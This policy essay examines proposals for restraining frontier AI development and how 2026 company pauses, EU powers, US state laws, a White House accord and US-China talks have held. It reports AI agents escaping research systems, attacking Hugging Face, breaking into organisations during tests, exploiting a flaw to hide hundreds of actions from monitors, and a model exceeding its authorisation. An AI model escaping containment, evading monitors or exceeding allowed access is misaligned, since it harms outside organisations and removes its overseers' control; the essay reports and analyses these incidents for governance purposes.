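Some strategists would rely on threats even without an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang call this approach Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other. If a state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and secret interference in training, then move to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres. The three argue that no government would try to gain dominance this way, because each would expect to be sabotaged.

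The proposal avoids some of the hardest negotiations. Rivals would not need to agree on training limits or admit inspectors, because each would use its own intelligence agencies. Data centres are large, fragile and dependent on power and cooling, so they are easier to disrupt than missiles in underground silos.

Deterrence works only if each side knows which actions will provoke an attack, and AI development has no event as clear as a missile launch. A dangerous training run can look much like a commercial one, and rivals may not see improvements in methods at all. An attack that came too early could start a war over a harmless project, and one that came too late would destroy chips but not the copied weights. Sabotage is therefore most useful before training ends, when the evidence of danger is likely to be weakest.

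Past attacks on nuclear programmes have mostly delayed them. Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly built by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and later expanded its programme. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq pursued a bomb more secretly. China and the United States would be much more dangerous to attack than Iran or Iraq, since both could respond with nuclear weapons. A threat of sabotage might still make each more cautious, but it could also lead them to hide their data centres underground or spread them out, which would make a verified agreement harder to reach.

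### Carlsmith's objections to a long halt

Carlsmith supports temporary restraint but doubts that governments could maintain it for long. One reason is that a country could obey every limit on large training runs while a small team secretly improved its algorithms, then use them if the agreement collapsed. The interviews and whistleblower protections in Scher's draft would make secret research riskier, especially for a large team. They would be less effective against a few loyal researchers inside a military laboratory, and hardly effective at all if AI systems did the research.

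He also thinks further development would be hard to approve. Rivals that agree to stop must later agree on which projects are safe enough to resume. A government might reject a good safety case because the project would benefit its rival, or approve a weak one because it wanted permission for its own project. Judging the evidence could also require access to closely guarded methods. Scher's draft has this problem even for medium-sized training runs, since American or Chinese inspectors could refuse consent. Deadlock would prolong the halt. Scher and coauthors would prefer that to a reckless restart, but a government that expected endless refusals would have more reason to leave the agreement.

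Carlsmith's concern about concentrated power applies to the authorities enforcing the halt. Officials who controlled the world's AI chips could favour particular companies or use the monitoring of researchers to target political opponents. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan could enable authoritarian abuse. They reply that racing is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivalled power. But they also think developers are unlikely to solve alignment in time, which would make that outcome less likely, so their main case for a halt is the risk of extinction. Preventing abuse would require legal limits on the enforcers, such as narrow powers and public reporting.

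A halt could also help authoritarian states gain on democracies. The United States would give up its lead in AI, while a government with no free press or independent courts might find it easier to cheat. Strong verification would reduce the risk of cheating but would not preserve the US lead. Carlsmith's objection matters most if the danger of losing control of AI is fairly small, because preserving a democratic lead is then worth more.

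For these reasons Carlsmith considers a few years of restraint more feasible than decades, and most of the evidence on enforcement supports him. During a short halt, secret research and chips have less time to accumulate, and governments need to resist commercial pressure for only a few years. Scher and colleagues agree that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they warn that it might not be long enough to solve alignment. If a halt ended on schedule with the problem unsolved, the same rivals would resume competing, probably with more chips than before.

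## Limits placed on AI so far, and how they have held

Governments have not tried anything like the halt that Scher and colleagues propose. Governments and AI companies have tried much milder limits, most of which date from 2026. For each limit, the main questions are who limited what, for how long, who checked, and what ended it.

### A letter and a pledge

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's open letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No leading laboratory stopped, and no government imposed a moratorium. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not then training GPT-5, but he criticised the letter and did not promise a pause. In May Google announced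 that it was already training Gemini, its next flagship model. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched an AI company, xAI, in July. No laboratory had any assurance from the letter that its competitors would stop too, so a laboratory that stopped alone could expect to fall behind.

Later that year Anthropic promised to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to manage them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that promise and rewrote the policy so that it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Leading companies release comparable models within months of one another, so Anthropic will seldom have such a lead. The danger from a model also doesn't depend on how far behind the competitors are.

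Anthropic's change is defensible if others will race regardless, because a careful company that stops would leave the field to less careful ones. But in a stag hunt, where each company does best to hold back if the others do, such an announcement also gives competitors more reason to expect a race. The pledge lasted less than two and a half years, and nobody outside the company could enforce it.

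### The company pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* that it had suspended internal access to a model trained for long tasks. The model had failed in ways OpenAI's tests had not caught. OpenAI stopped more of its work after learning that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests, also paused some work that summer. Most of these pauses concerned reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results.

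| Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | External tests of hacking ability, and higher-risk reinforcement learning | Several weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |

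These pauses were only partial. In its summer pause, OpenAI stopped the kind of work that had gone wrong but kept its income. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued during that time.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the inference compute it covers. Staff are expected to stop any activity that triggers a highest-priority alert if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An outside inspector could one day use records from such a system, but for now only OpenAI sees them.

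OpenAI also slowed work on Astra, a then unreleased model. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical" hacking ability under the company's own safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. Axios wrote that this might be the first time a leading laboratory had committed to slowing one of its models over such concerns. By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold but that its safeguards were good enough for release, and it began the rollout two days later.

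OpenAI published its evidence for that decision in *Path to Astra* (2026), including a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, went after those targets in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI designed the test, ran it and decided what result was good enough. It was also rewriting the framework at the time, because models were reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The old thresholds may well have needed revision, but OpenAI is not firmly bound by limits it can revise when it reaches them.

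The autumn pause began after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access on 20 September. OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its research systems, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that no route was both trivial to exploit and hidden from its monitors. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed work on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, so outsiders could not tell in the meantime that the pause had ended.

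OpenAI does let some outsiders review its internal systems. The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research published results from a pilot review. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The review was real scrutiny by people with no stake in a restart, but it did not give them the power to prevent one.

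On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to offer the public in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do. Four weeks earlier OpenAI had called the original Astra its "most aligned model to date", so a good result for one model evidently does not carry over to its successor. No law required the cancellation, and OpenAI still had the original Astra to sell.

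### Calls to slow down together

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Altman agreed and promised to match Anthropic on evaluators, and Musk endorsed the essay. Employees also published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

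The essay's proposal that companies slow down together accounts for competition more fully than Anthropic's old pledge did. But Anthropic committed only to the first proposal, which it could carry out without slowing down. The second is harder, and competitors that agree to limit their output may also break competition law unless a government approves the arrangement. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that by December it was still unclear how much oversight the companies would accept.

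### The European Union's new powers

The European Union's powers over finished models are now stronger than any company promise. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

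The European Commission first used its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act on 29 August, when its AI Office sent developers legally binding requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, some requests concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself.

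In October the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about break-ins by their AI agents. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that officials planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies.

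The companies may contest the Commission's authority. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers think the AI Act covers models on the market but not models still in testing. A Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, which the official believed had happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, the Commission can act only after containment has failed. Bloomberg's sources suggest a broader argument, that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research, and a court may have to decide between the two.

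### State laws in America

Three American states have passed laws on the most powerful AI models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as centered on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law has been in force since January 2026 and gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident. The New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027, so nobody yet knows how well they work.

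Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March 2026. It shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and register with the state through a portal that opened on 10 November. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) adds that these companies must send the regulator a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. This requirement covers unreleased models, which some lawyers think European law leaves out. A week after the portal opened, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI law.

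Illinois adds independent audits of companies' compliance, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An auditor could discover that a company had ignored its own framework, which a regulator reading the company's summaries might miss. But the laws in these states fall short of strict regulation, because developers report their plans and failures without first having to persuade an authority that a model is safe.

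The penalties are modest too. New York's maximum for a repeated violation is $3 million. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.015 per cent of revenue, while the European maximum would be $600 million.

The RAISE Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later rounds of training. That threshold is a hundred times the limit on training in Scher's draft treaty. The law will also weaken as methods improve. If the computation needed to match a given model halves every eight months, then two years later a developer could match a model trained at the threshold with about 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations. The law would not cover the new model unless New York lowered the threshold.

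### The White House accord and Congress

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that it creates no penalties, names no auditors and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance.

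After a meeting in December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by that date (Reuters, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). These deadlines make a broken promise easier to see, but the text still doesn't define the auditor's tests.

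Other parts of the federal government could apply existing law. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, is investigating leading AI companies. The law firm Baker Botts expects the commission to demand documents and testimony from executives (*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned that companies may use safety worries to lobby for rules that keep out competitors.

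Several proposals in Congress would go further than the accord. In July, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill concerns systems offered to other people and excludes incidents in structured testing. The bill might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face that helped inspire it, because that attack began in a test and mostly involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

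Anthropic has circulated its own AI safety bill. Outside evaluators would regularly review the largest developers, but the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no disclosed incident has caused harm on that scale. Officials could act before harm occurred as well as after, but acting beforehand would require them to prove what a model might do.

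Federal law could also weaken state AI laws. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would stop states from adding new duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, all of which the New York and Illinois laws cover. In November Trahan outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws, but she had not published its text by late that month.

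Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 and 67 votes if everyone is present, so a bill that Trump opposed would need dozens of Republican votes. Both parties have shown some interest in AI legislation, and in one exit poll 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) still describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

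### Talks between the United States and China

In September the United States and China agreed to hold what Washington calls a Super Intelligence Dialogue, which would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent lists its purposes as preventing misunderstandings, sharing ways to test advanced models, keeping human judgment in control, and setting up a direct channel for warning of serious incidents.

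After the November meeting, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Each side can therefore interpret "involved" as it likes, and neither can check whether the other's officers approve each decision or only watch a screen. On the same trip, Trump repeated his opposition to international controls on AI.

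A warning channel is still useful. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory into Chinese computers, a quick call might stop Beijing from treating it as an attack. Regular meetings could also help build the common knowledge of the danger that Abraham and colleagues consider necessary for restraint. But neither government has agreed to reduce AI training, and the United States continues to restrict China's access to the most advanced chips. In November, a push in Congress for tighter limits on selling those chips gained support from both parties. Such limits slow a rival without requiring American developers to restrain themselves.

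### How the results compare with the properties

Each company paused on its own after an incident, only briefly, and decided for itself when to resume. AI's usefulness helps explain why the pauses were short. OpenAI's two general pauses lasted 25 days in total, and open-weight models have been trailing closed ones by about four months, so there was little risk that open-weight models would overtake OpenAI in that time. Its closest commercial competitors were nearer. These pauses don't show what a company would do if it were about to lose its lead by pausing.

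Compliance was as hard to verify as the arms control record suggests. From outside a data centre, resumed training looks much like heavy customer use, which is one reason a company could restart training three weeks before telling anyone. The state laws avoid this problem by requiring documents instead of inspections of what the chips are doing. This makes the laws easier to pass but limits what they can prevent. Smaller developers below the laws' revenue thresholds have fewer duties, but falling training costs are bringing more of them within reach of dangerous capabilities.

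Autonomy and goal-directedness made existing rules fit these agents badly, because lawmakers usually regulate a product when someone sells it, and the agents did harm before anyone could buy them. But these traits also gave the companies a selfish reason to stop, since a system that ignores its limits threatens its owner's computers and reputation too. This is a small version of the argument that rivals may hold back from a technology they cannot control, though the motive lasted only until the companies believed they had fixed the faults.

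The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra fits the pattern less well, because OpenAI gave up a planned product without waiting for an attack on outsiders or an order from a regulator. It may have done so because it feared another public incident. One company also made most of the pauses, all within three months, so its managers and its recent embarrassment could explain the pattern just as well as the properties of AI do.

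### First steps, or restraint that competition will undo

Supporters of binding limits can point to recombinant DNA, where a voluntary pause in 1974 led to conditions on federal grants within two years, and to nuclear inspection, which began with a few research reactors. The accord will give auditors practice, and the states are building the portals, writing the definitions and hiring the staff that a licensing system would need. The companies themselves are asking for some of these rules. In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI urged California to require monitoring during training, after its own agents had got out of control. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

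The opposing case relies on examples of safety conflicting with competition. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, although it had made safety central to its public identity. Even the biologists of 1974, who had no products to protect and no competitors worth billions of dollars, became less careful once they were close to making insulin. A weaker national law could also replace stricter state laws. European officials face pressure from Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies. Formal cases against two such companies could increase the tension.

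These arguments mostly concern different kinds of limit. Reporting and audits cost a company little compared with its revenue, and a rule that also covers its competitors doesn't put it at a disadvantage, so the recent laws are fair evidence that such duties will spread. There is much less evidence that governments or companies will limit how capable models become. A few bills would let officials block a dangerous model, but the companies' own pauses all ended, or are likely to end, with more capable systems. No company has yet paused long enough for a competitor to catch up.
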